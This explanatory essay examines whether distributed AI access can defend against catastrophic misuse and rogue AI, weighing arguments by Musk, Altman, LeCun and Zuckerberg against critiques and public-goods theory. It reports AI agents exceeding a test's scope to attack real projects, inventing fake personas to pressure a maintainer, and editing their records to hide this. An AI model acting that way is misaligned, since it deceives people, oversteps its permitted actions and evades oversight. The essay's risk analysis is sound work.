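# Defending against catastrophic AI misuse with many well-intentioned AI users, and how many of them must succeed

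## Catastrophic misuse, rogue AI and what defenders can do

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of a society. Examples include an engineered epidemic and a cyberattack that leaves a country without electricity or payment systems for months. One proposed protection is distributed defence, in which a society relies on many independent people and organisations with their own AI, rather than on a single authority or on keeping AI out of attackers' hands. Its supporters expect the well-meaning majority to outmatch the few who want to do harm. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how many defenders have to succeed, and how often.

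A defender is anyone who uses AI to prevent, detect, stop or recover from an attack. Defenders include governments, hospital IT departments and volunteers who maintain free software.

### Misuse, crime, accident and rogue AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines malicious use broadly as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm on purpose. Most of what fits that definition is ordinary crime, such as scams, blackmail and ransomware. Catastrophic misuse differs in scale and usually in motive. A thief wants money and needs the victim's bank to keep working, whereas a malicious actor, in the sense that matters for catastrophes, is a person, group or state that sets out to cause mass harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world,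 killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The fear is that AI will help such groups cause harm closer to the scale they intend.

No sharp line or agreed death toll separates catastrophic misuse from ordinary crime. A gang that shuts down hospitals for ransom, for example, may kill people without intending to. But the difference in scale changes what a defence has to achieve, because societies can live with widespread fraud but could not live with a deliberately caused epidemic every year.

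*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misuse from accidents by intention. Misuse is when the user intends the harm, and an accident is when someone uses AI in a way that has a worrying chance of causing harm nobody intended. If a laboratory uses AI to help design a vaccine and lets a dangerous virus escape, that is an accident even if many people die.

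Rogue AI is an AI system that pursues harmful goals outside anyone's control, whether someone released it on purpose or it escaped by accident. Bengio and colleagues call this "loss of control" and say it would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it enough access to do damage. Misuse can produce rogue AI. For example, someone might instruct a system to escape, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. In 2023 an anonymous programmer built an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some messages on Twitter, but made no progress toward its goal.

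Attacks can also start without a malicious person. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several AI systems a hacking exercise with internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs the systems went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, one system wrote malicious code for a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI shut everything down within about an hour of discovering the problem, so this was not rogue AI in the full sense. Faulty instructions had made some runs look unsolvable by permitted means, but the behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions. Models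 from more than one company have behaved this way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar conduct by an OpenAI model, more often than by two of its predecessors.

It made no difference to the maintainer whether a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a rogue AI had sent the code. This is the main reason people propose the same defences against misuse and rogue AI. Reviewing code, fixing flaws, disconnecting infected machines and keeping backups all work against an attack, whatever the motive behind it. Bernardi and colleagues therefore apply one framework of countermeasures both to terrorist attacks on infrastructure and to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which is slower than an AI system escaping.

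Defenses against catastrophic misuse and rogue AI overlap only partly. The threat of prison deters some people but would not obviously deter an AI. A rogue AI might also be a copy of the same model the defenders use.

### Models, agents and open weights

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train the model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on an enormous number of examples while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until it produces the outputs they want. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

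An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works in a loop with little or no human supervision. It plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next. For example, a model is an agent when it is left overnight to find and repair the flaws in a company's website, but not when it only explains in a chat window what a software flaw is.

With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send in requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which has advantages for defenders. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions that users can adapt such a model, keep their data to themselves and rely on a model that no provider can change or switch off.

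People who download a model can avoid or remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers or staff who close suspicious accounts, work only when the company runs the model, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Others are trained into the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a new owner can undo this by training it further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a small team can do this cheaply. The developer can't recall the model either, because even if websites delete their copies, those on private disks remain.

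A more robust method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that retraining has less to restore. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this resisted harmful retraining ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

The time this leaves defenders depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can count on a head start of roughly that length at most, and only if the companies keep attackers away from the closed models in the meantime.

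### What agents can do at the end of 2026

All this was fairly hypothetical while AI systems could not carry out a serious attack from start to finish. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how, by December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder one. Zero Energy imitates a research company's network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models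 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Some of the test's conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the network may have been more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Help Net Security, thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some share of British company networks on their own, and he expects open-weight models of similar ability during 2027. He does not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. For distributed defence, the missing security team is the most important caveat, because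 the test doesn't show what happens when someone actively defends the network.

The AI skills that help attackers can also help defenders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mentions that defenders have made significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. The evidence is less direct in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

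### The four jobs of defence

Defenders work to prevent attacks, detect them, stop them and recover from them. A bank does all four for its customers. It prevents many thefts by asking for a code from the customer's phone before it sends money to someone new. Its software detects when a card is used in Lisbon an hour after it paid for lunch in Leeds. The bank then freezes the card, refunds the money and sends a new card.

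Larger attacks call for the same jobs, with different people doing them. Most of the examples below come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Job | Computer attack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Repair known flaws; require a second proof of identity at login | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that makers do not supply dangerous sequences |
| Detect | Monitor the network for signs of intrusion | Run early-warning networks that look for unusual pathogens |
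| Stop | Cut infected machines off from the rest | Trace contacts and quarantine the infected |
| Recover | Restore systems from offline backups | Treat and vaccinate people from stockpiles |

None of these measures is new, and most of what Haigh advised British organisations to do after the Zero Energy test is in the middle column. But he now wants them to repair flaws faster, within hours rather than days. It is mostly unknown how well such measures work against attackers who use AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence either way.

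Doing one job well can partly make up for doing another badly. For example, a company with good backups can tolerate a few more break-ins. But recovery can make up for less as the harm approaches mass death, because it can't bring back the dead, so more of the burden falls on the three earlier jobs.

What defenders can do also depends on cost. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker spends. If cancelling a dollar of attack takes ten dollars of defence, the balance favours the attacker. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives an extreme case in which developing a new virus costs perhaps $100,000 and creating a vaccine against it costs over $1 billion. That is a ratio of ten thousand to one, but the comparison leaves out cheaper ways to fight an epidemic.

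### Two meanings of "how many must succeed"

The question of how many defenders must succeed conflates the share of defenders who must do their part with the share of serious attempts that defence must stop before they become catastrophes. The second share is the stopping rate that defence needs.

Suppose twenty volunteers review every change to a piece of free software, and any one of them can block a change. Over a year, attackers submit fifty malicious changes. One alert reviewer, or 5% of the defenders, is enough to stop each one. But if a single accepted change would give the attackers control of every power station that runs the software, the reviewers have to block all fifty. "Only one defender needs to succeed" and "the defence must never fail" are therefore both correct descriptions of this project.

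The maintainer in AISI's incident was in much the same position. One person's refusal was enough to keep the malicious code out. But AISI found that when somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

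## The argument that many good actors with AI will stop the few bad ones

Distributed defence had prominent supporters long before AI could carry out a serious attack. Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued for it in December 2015, when they founded the AI company OpenAI. Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg later made the same argument at Meta, which owns Facebook.

### From OpenAI to Meta

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, and its founders worried that powerful AI would end up with a single owner, such as Google. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) reproduces an account of a dinner where they discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They preferred many, because the systems could check each other, much as people work together to stop criminals. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy at the time that the best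 defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Levy asked the two founders whether a "Dr. Evil" could also use OpenAI's work. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Altman's reply at length. He said people already protect themselves against such characters through "the fact that most humans are good", and he expected a great many AIs to work against the occasional bad actor. He was more frightened of a single AI far stronger than all others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reprints the part of the interview in which Musk hoped that each person's AI would act as an extension of that person's will. The new company's website was a little more guarded, describing AI that would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to MIT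 Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Canadian outlet The Hub in June 2023 that good people will have more powerful AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" than bad ones. He gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. In January 2024 he told TIME that society could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad people never got it, or open it up so that progress was fast and bad people always stayed behind. He preferred to open it up, and described the result as "my good AI against your bad AI."

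Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in his July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and other large institutions can keep smaller bad actors in check because they have more computing power to run the models. A year later he sounded less sure about openness, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025).

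Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, is Zuckerberg's fullest statement of the argument. He proposes giving everyone superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, and calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single AI could be benevolent to all of them, however well it was designed. In his view, safety has to come from many people and businesses whose AI agents pursue different goals and check each other. His argument relies mostly on people having competing interests, whereas Altman and LeCun rely on most people being good.

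LeCun has since left Meta, and he now relies more on the claim that the danger is small. In a United Nations speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the risks of hacking and bioweapons very widely overstated and compared limits on AI to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. If he is right about the risks, defenders have less to do and the argument is much easier to defend. But in 2024 he based his low estimate partly on models being unable to plan anything unfamiliar, and in 2026 two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened test network without human help.

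### The six premises

None of these men has set the argument out step by step. Put together from their statements, it has six premises:

1. Well-meaning people far outnumber malicious ones.
2. The well-meaning will have equal or better AI, and more computing power to run it on.
3. Their AI will do what they want.
4. Their numbers and resources will turn into protection.
5. That protection will be good enough to prevent catastrophe.
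6. Restricting access to AI would be worse, because it would concentrate power.

The first five premises are about whether defence works. The sixth compares relying on defence with the alternative, so someone who opposes concentrated power strongly enough could favour spreading AI even if defence sometimes failed.

| Premise | Musk and Altman, 2015 | LeCun, 2023–24 | Zuckerberg, 2024 | Zuckerberg, 2026 |
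|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More good people | Stated | Stated | Unstated | Unstated |
| 2. Equal or better AI, more computing power | Partly: everyone gets the same AI | Stated | Stated, for governments and large institutions | Stated, for police and armies |
| 3. AI does what its owners want | Unstated, though Musk hopes for it | Stated | Partly: public scrutiny makes models safer | Stated, as a consequence of wide use |
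| 4. Numbers and resources protect | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 5. Protection is good enough | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Stated |
| 6. Restriction is worse | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |

Everyone in the table states the sixth premise, and it may be LeCun's main one. In March 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Some people who dislike Meta also support the premise. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thinks shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting voting and benefits systems from hackers. But he wants many competing developers, and says only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).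 Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt make the related point, for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, that a company that gives AI to billions of people can make each of them more capable and still end up with more power itself.

The first premise is hard to dispute if it is only about how many people want mass death, but it matters less than it seems to because a malicious actor can also be a state with thousands of skilled employees and a large budget. Against such an opponent, the argument depends on the second premise, which universal access doesn't guarantee. Zuckerberg proposes free AI for everyone and an auction for extra computing power. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone*, objects that auctions give the most to whoever pays the most. A hostile intelligence service can outbid a county hospital. Trajano and Luyt add that connections, electricity and digital skills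 vary widely across Southeast Asia, so the same free app would help some defenders far more than others.

Zuckerberg infers the third premise from users' trust. He says people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, developers must have solved alignment, by which he means getting an agent to share its user's goals. But people learn to trust an agent from ordinary tasks. After an agent has booked flights faithfully for two years, its owner still doesn't know what it would do if someone else's AI tried to turn it against them. LeCun argues instead that AI will be "subservient to us" because engineers choose its goals. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* quotes the economist Alex Imas, who doubts that people would control a superintelligence at all.

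Only Zuckerberg's 2026 essay states the fifth premise outright. He writes that wide use of trusted agents "should be sufficient" to create the balance of power that a safe future needs. LeCun says only that the bad guys will trail behind, but an attacker who trails behind can still succeed once. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that society can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but the complaint is fair, because Zuckerberg proposes to adjust the strategy for biology if harmful examples begin to appear, and the first example might already be a catastrophe.

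### Everyone checks everyone, or the police have more

The premises don't specify who stops the bad actors. In one version of the argument, millions of people and firms use AI to check one another and to protect themselves and their neighbours, and nobody has to be in charge. In the other, police, armies and similar bodies hold a larger share of AI than any attacker and do most of the stopping. A society that relies on the first version should spread AI fairly evenly, while one that relies on the second must ensure that trustworthy bodies keep the larger share.

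LeCun makes both versions of the argument in a single TIME interview. He first says that "society in general, the good guys" must stay ahead. A few questions later he says that smarter, good AIs will take down the badly behaved ones "the same way we have police or armies". His example of content moderation fits the police version better. Meta can inspect public posts on its own social networks and delete what it finds, but no defender has that kind of control over every private computer and laboratory.

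Zuckerberg does the same in his essay. He first imagines everyone having a superintelligence for cybersecurity, and thinks this would make all systems more secure. When he turns to misuse, he says that police and armies already have more weapons and intelligence than the public, and that with AI they will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He wants the government to get new models early, but he also wants a balance of power that favours individuals over institutions. These two wishes are compatible if the state is stronger than any gang and weaker than the public as a whole, which is roughly what democracies aim for. But he doesn't say how much AI the state and the public should each have, and giving everyone access doesn't determine that. If the government itself is the malicious actor, relying on police and armies for defence gives the attacker the larger share of AI.

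Billy Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME, also objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, but would not have one over AI in a world of open-source models. LeCun replied that although Americans can buy guns anywhere, the police still have a legal monopoly on force.

LeCun is right that a legal monopoly can survive when many citizens own guns, but Americans can't buy nuclear warheads or nerve gas. Governments try to keep weapons that can kill thousands out of private hands, rather than relying on having more of them than criminals do. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the one the police use, the police lose this protection, though they keep their legal powers and extra computing power. The extra computing power might still be enough against some attacks. But supporters of the police version can't cite the record of real police forces as evidence,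 because those forces built that record while the law restricted what everyone else could own.

### Alexander's reply to OpenAI

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Musk and Altman within a week. He begins with a parable about rich, clever people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, and they send the instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembly sets the bomb off and destroys half the planet, and the whole planet is destroyed within a week.

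Alexander thought that Levy and Altman, in worrying about who would use a powerful AI, had assumed that anyone could use it and stay in control. He suggested forgetting Dr. Evil and imagining a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and so works faster. If Dr. Good also publishes his results as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and finish first, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon a powerful AI is built.

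This is an objection to the third premise, and a majority of good people doesn't answer it, because many well-meaning people are careless and one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. The objection has held up better than most predictions from 2015. According to Chan and Ortutay, AI models hacked other companies at least three times in the months before Zuckerberg's essay, and one of the models was Meta's.

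Alexander's other main objection is that AI might improve too quickly for this defence to work. Altman's many AIs can restrain a bad one only if they are about as strong as it is. Alexander feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by 1 February. There would then be no period when everybody had a comparable AI to defend themselves. He granted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow and AIs were easy to correct.

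So far progress has been closer to his slow case. AI systems have improved over years rather than in a single month, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. This supports distributed defence, though the pattern may not last. Zuckerberg accepts that an AI able to improve itself could, in theory, become more powerful than everyone else's AI combined.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who campaigned for openness, gave a different answer in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need large computing resources, so Dr. Amoral would find it difficult to just download the plans and flip a switch. He was right that advanced AI would be expensive. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. But the expense is mainly an obstacle to someone who has only the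 plans. Training a model costs far more than running it, and a company that publishes the trained weights spares other users the cost of training.

Alexander was less convincing about the sixth premise. He doubted that a company with the best AI would be much of a threat, since governments break up or regulate companies that grow too powerful. He argued that a company could outpace the government only if AI advanced very suddenly, and that in that case Dr. Evil would be a real danger and OpenAI should not be giving him its research. That may be a good answer to Altman's worry about Google, but it does little to address the worry that the government will control the AI or side with the company that does.

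OpenAI's founders read the essay. About two weeks after it appeared, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the emails during a legal dispute with him. They show that the founders privately expected to scale back the openness they had just announced. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's worries, also had a mixed view of openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he expected it to be mostly beneficial in the short term but found its later effects much harder to judge.

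Altman still holds the sixth premise. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports that he warned in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. That same month, OpenAI delayed a model because of its hacking ability, and Altman said he did not want to keep powerful models "to a chosen few". Musk has moved further from his 2015 position. Fortune reported that he now wants rival companies to review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort.

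### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg's main illustration in the 2026 essay is a thought experiment about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, because one side now often has more skill and money than the other.

The argument is plausible for courts. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant over a deposit. The tenant learns of the claim in advance and sees the evidence. Both sides get to speak under the same rules, a judge with no stake in the matter decides, and the loser can often appeal. When the two lawyers are equally good, their skills roughly cancel out and the facts count for more.

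Now suppose that a group wants to shut down the tenant's power station, and that the group and the station's engineers have equally good AI. The attackers choose the day and don't announce it, and they may have spent six months preparing while the engineers were running the station. The two sides don't have to take turns, and there is no judge, so being in the right doesn't help the engineers. If people die in the blackout, that can't be reversed the way a verdict can be on appeal. Equal skill made the trial fairer because the court had already removed the advantages of surprise and preparation, which the attackers still have.

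Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes this criticism more generally. Zuckerberg says that people with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", but people design a democracy's checks and balances by writing constitutions and setting up institutions that can constrain one another. Without such arrangements, competing interests can also lead to arms races, collusion and black markets. Societies could build something like a court for AI, for example by requiring companies to report attacks and by prosecuting the attackers. But those institutions would then provide much of the safety, and giving more people AI would not create them.

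The thought experiment does support the weaker conclusion that it is better for both sides to have a powerful tool than for only the aggressor to have it. If attackers will get strong AI whatever anyone does, defenders should have it too. But Zuckerberg only compares one person having the technology with everyone having it, and he makes the same comparison for cybersecurity and business. This leaves out the possibility of giving hospitals and software maintainers a new model some months before the general public.

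### The gun comparison

David Wroe, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, responded to Zuckerberg by comparing him to American gun-rights advocates, who say that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, Wroe asks readers to imagine giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth in the hope that the good would outshoot the bad. He points out that Cold War strategists spent whole careers looking for a stable balance between two main nuclear powers, and that a balance among billions would be far harder to find. Even if one exists, the world could suffer a great deal of destruction before reaching it.

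LeCun had already brought up American guns in his own defence. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun answered that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. This was a reasonable comparison of dangers in early 2024. But it was an awkward way to reassure people about AI, because well-meaning gun owners vastly outnumber murderers in the United States, and by his own account guns are still a danger there.

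The comparison is good evidence that the fourth premise doesn't follow directly from the first two. Good people can outnumber attackers and be armed, yet still fail to protect each other. An attacker picks a time and place, and most armed citizens are somewhere else. Those present may react too late or be unable to identify the attacker.

The comparison with guns is much weaker evidence that AI in everyone's hands would make the world more dangerous overall. More than half of gun deaths in the United States are suicides, which have nothing to do with whether good people can stop bad ones. Guns also have few uses besides shooting, whereas AI can help develop medicines, and Wroe calls it a possible godsend. He wants elected governments to regulate AI but doesn't want to keep it from the public. He objects that Zuckerberg treats concentrated power as the only alternative to open distribution.

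Wroe also points out that Zuckerberg relies on controls over physical materials for biological weapons. If the strategy needs an exception for the most dangerous case, he argues, it can't be very reliable for computer attacks either. That doesn't follow, because a defence can work well against one kind of attack and badly against another. The gun comparison fits computer attacks worst. A gun may deter or stop an attacker, but it can't make people less vulnerable to bullets, whereas AI can make software much harder to attack. If one volunteer's AI finds a flaw in a program that ten thousand hospitals use, the program's maintainers can send the same repair to all of them. One volunteer can therefore help protect far more people than a gun owner could, although the repair helps only the hospitals that install it.

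## How many defenders must succeed: one, most or nearly all

One volunteer can find a software flaw for everyone, but every hospital that uses the program has to install the fix. Economists study this difference as part of the theory of public goods, such as clean air or a low risk of war, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't help provide them. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also depend on a single person, whose success is enough for everyone or whose failure undoes everyone else's work.

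### Four ways for efforts to add up

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks recounts Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, however high the other dykes are. Holding back the sea is therefore a weakest-link task, which fails for everyone if any one participant fails.

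A best-shot task is done for everyone as soon as one participant succeeds. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, where one successful interception protects the whole planet and a second adds nothing. Cuts to greenhouse gases add up, and every tonne counts the same whoever cuts it. Stopping an epidemic is a threshold task, which is done once a certain share of participants succeed.

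Suppose K defenders work independently and each succeeds with probability p. A best-shot task fails only if all of them fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^K. A weakest-link task needs all of them to succeed.

| Type | What counts | Result with K defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The best single effort | Succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K |
| Sum | The total | Kp successes on average, each worth something |
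| Threshold | Whether at least m succeed | Succeeds with the binomial probability of m or more successes: the sum of C(K, j) p^j (1 − p)^(K − j) for j from m to K, where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j defenders out of K |
| Weakest link | The worst single effort | Succeeds with probability p^K |

A best-shot task, which needs only one defender to succeed, succeeds 99.4% of the time with 100 defenders who each have a 5% chance. A weakest-link task, which needs every defender to succeed, succeeds only 37% of the time with 1,000 defenders who each have a 99.9% chance. Raising that to 99% would require each defender to fail only about once in 100,000 tries. Adding 100 defenders to the best-shot task makes failure almost impossible, but adding 1,000 to the weakest-link task cuts its chance of success from 37% to 14%.

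The share of people who must be immune to make an epidemic shrink depends on R, the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If a share s of the population is immune, each case infects only R(1 − s) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, so s must exceed 1 − 1/R. If each case infects three others, 67% of people must be immune. The share rises to 75% at an R of 4 and 95% at an R of 20, according to *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*. For measles, *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* gives a required share of 83% to 98%, so a threshold task can require nearly everyone to succeed.

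When p is close to the threshold, a small change in p greatly changes the chance of success. Suppose 667 people in a town of 1,000 must be immune. The town has about a 99% chance of reaching that number if each person has a 70% chance of becoming immune, but only about a 4% chance if each person has a 64% chance.

All these figures assume that defenders succeed or fail independently, but defenders who use the same AI model don't. If the model can't detect a fifth of all flaws, people who rely on it will find a given flaw at most 80% of the time, however many of them look. In a weakest-link task, though, it can help if defenders succeed or fail together. If a thousand computers get their repairs from one server that works 99.9% of the time, all thousand will be repaired 99.9% of the time, compared with 37% if each had an independent 99.9% chance.

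### Which jobs are which

| Defensive job | Type | How many must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a particular software flaw | Best shot | One |
| Notice a new outbreak | Best shot | One, if others act on the alarm |
| Design a vaccine | Best shot | One |
| Make vaccine doses | Sum | Every factory adds some |
| Immunise a population | Threshold | 67% when each case infects three others |
| Install a repair across a network | Closer to weakest link | Nearly all machines |
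| Screen DNA orders | Closer to weakest link | Nearly all suppliers |

Finding a flaw in a program is a best-shot task because one good report is enough for the maintainer to repair it. But each flaw has to be found separately. If a program has fifty flaws and an attacker needs only one, defenders have to find whichever one the attacker would have found, and a hundred volunteers who all find the same easy flaw have not made the program safe. Designing a vaccine is a clearer best-shot task, since other manufacturers can copy a design that works.

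Installing repairs is harder to classify. Within one company's network it is close to a weakest-link task, because an intruder who gets into one neglected machine can often move on to the others. Across unconnected companies it is closer to a sum, because each repair removes one opening for attackers. If the attack is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, repairs work much like vaccinations, and there may be a threshold share of repaired machines above which the program dies out.

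An attacker whose order fails one DNA supplier's screening can try another supplier, so the least careful supplier sets the level of protection for everyone. Screening is only "closer to" a weakest-link task because an attacker who buys the DNA still has to build the pathogen and release it, and may fail or get caught.

Population immunity best fits the threshold type, but individual decisions about whether to get vaccinated don't always fit it. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of models of these decisions, treats vaccination as a threshold problem in some circumstances and as a problem of coordination or of waiting for someone else to volunteer in others.

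Most real defences require several of these jobs to succeed in sequence. Suppose a hundred volunteers look for a flaw, with the earlier 99.4% chance of success, and a thousand machines must then all install the repair, with the earlier 37% chance. The whole defence has a 37% chance of working. Doubling the number of volunteers leaves it at 37%, because they were already almost certain to find the flaw. Cutting each machine's failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises it to 90%. Supporters of distributed defence tend to give examples of discovery, but finding a flaw doesn't protect a network that fails to install the repair.

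How well one job in a chain is done can also change how many people must succeed at another. Stopping an epidemic with a vaccine requires somebody to notice the epidemic, somebody to design the vaccine, factories to make it and enough people to take it. A better design lowers the number who have to take it, so one excellent laboratory can make up for a good deal of public reluctance. In *A COVID-19 vaccination model for Aotearoa New Zealand*, when each case infects three others, the share of people who have to be vaccinated ranges from 68% to 95%, depending on how well the vaccine works.

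Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use Hirshleifer's types to sort work on AI safety. They count breakthroughs such as better formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should) as best-shot tasks, but add that the solutions must be able to spread worldwide. They count basic monitoring of AI development as a weakest-link task because unsafe development in any one country could endanger all the others.

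### Who does the work

The formulas take p as given, but how hard people try depends on what they stand to gain. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models who makes the effort when all participants consider only their own interests. Each participant keeps working until the extra reliability from another hour is no longer worth the effort to them. Anyone who benefits from others' work without contributing is a free rider.

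Suppose a bank, a hospital and a small shop rely on the same free program. If each had to do all the security reviewing itself, the bank would do 40 hours a month, the hospital 25 and the shop 5. When security depends on the total hours, the bank does all 40. The hospital and the shop do nothing, because the program already gets more review than either would have done alone. Varian finds that in best-shot tasks, too, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything.

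Forty hours is still too few, because the bank ignores what its work is worth to the other two. The bank may also be the wrong one to do the reviewing. If the shop's owner used to be a security engineer and could do it in half the time, the group would spend less time overall by having the owner do it, but the owner doesn't care enough to volunteer.

Now suppose that the three share a network and each must secure its own part, so an intruder can get in through the least secure part. Neither the bank nor the hospital gains anything by being more careful than the shop, so all three spend at most 5 hours. In a weakest-link task, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone.

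Varian also considers what happens as more people join, if some find the work harder than others. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the system becomes more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is very good at the job. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who is very bad at it, so a system that depends on its weakest member becomes less reliable. This weakens any argument for distributed defence that relies on the sheer number of well-meaning people, because adding people helps with discovery but does harm wherever each new person is also a new way in for attackers.

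The better argument for giving everyone AI is that it could make security easier for the least careful people. If an AI agent installs security fixes overnight without a shop's owner having to think about it, the shop may end up as secure as a bank. This would strengthen the weakest defenders, which adding more volunteers could not do.

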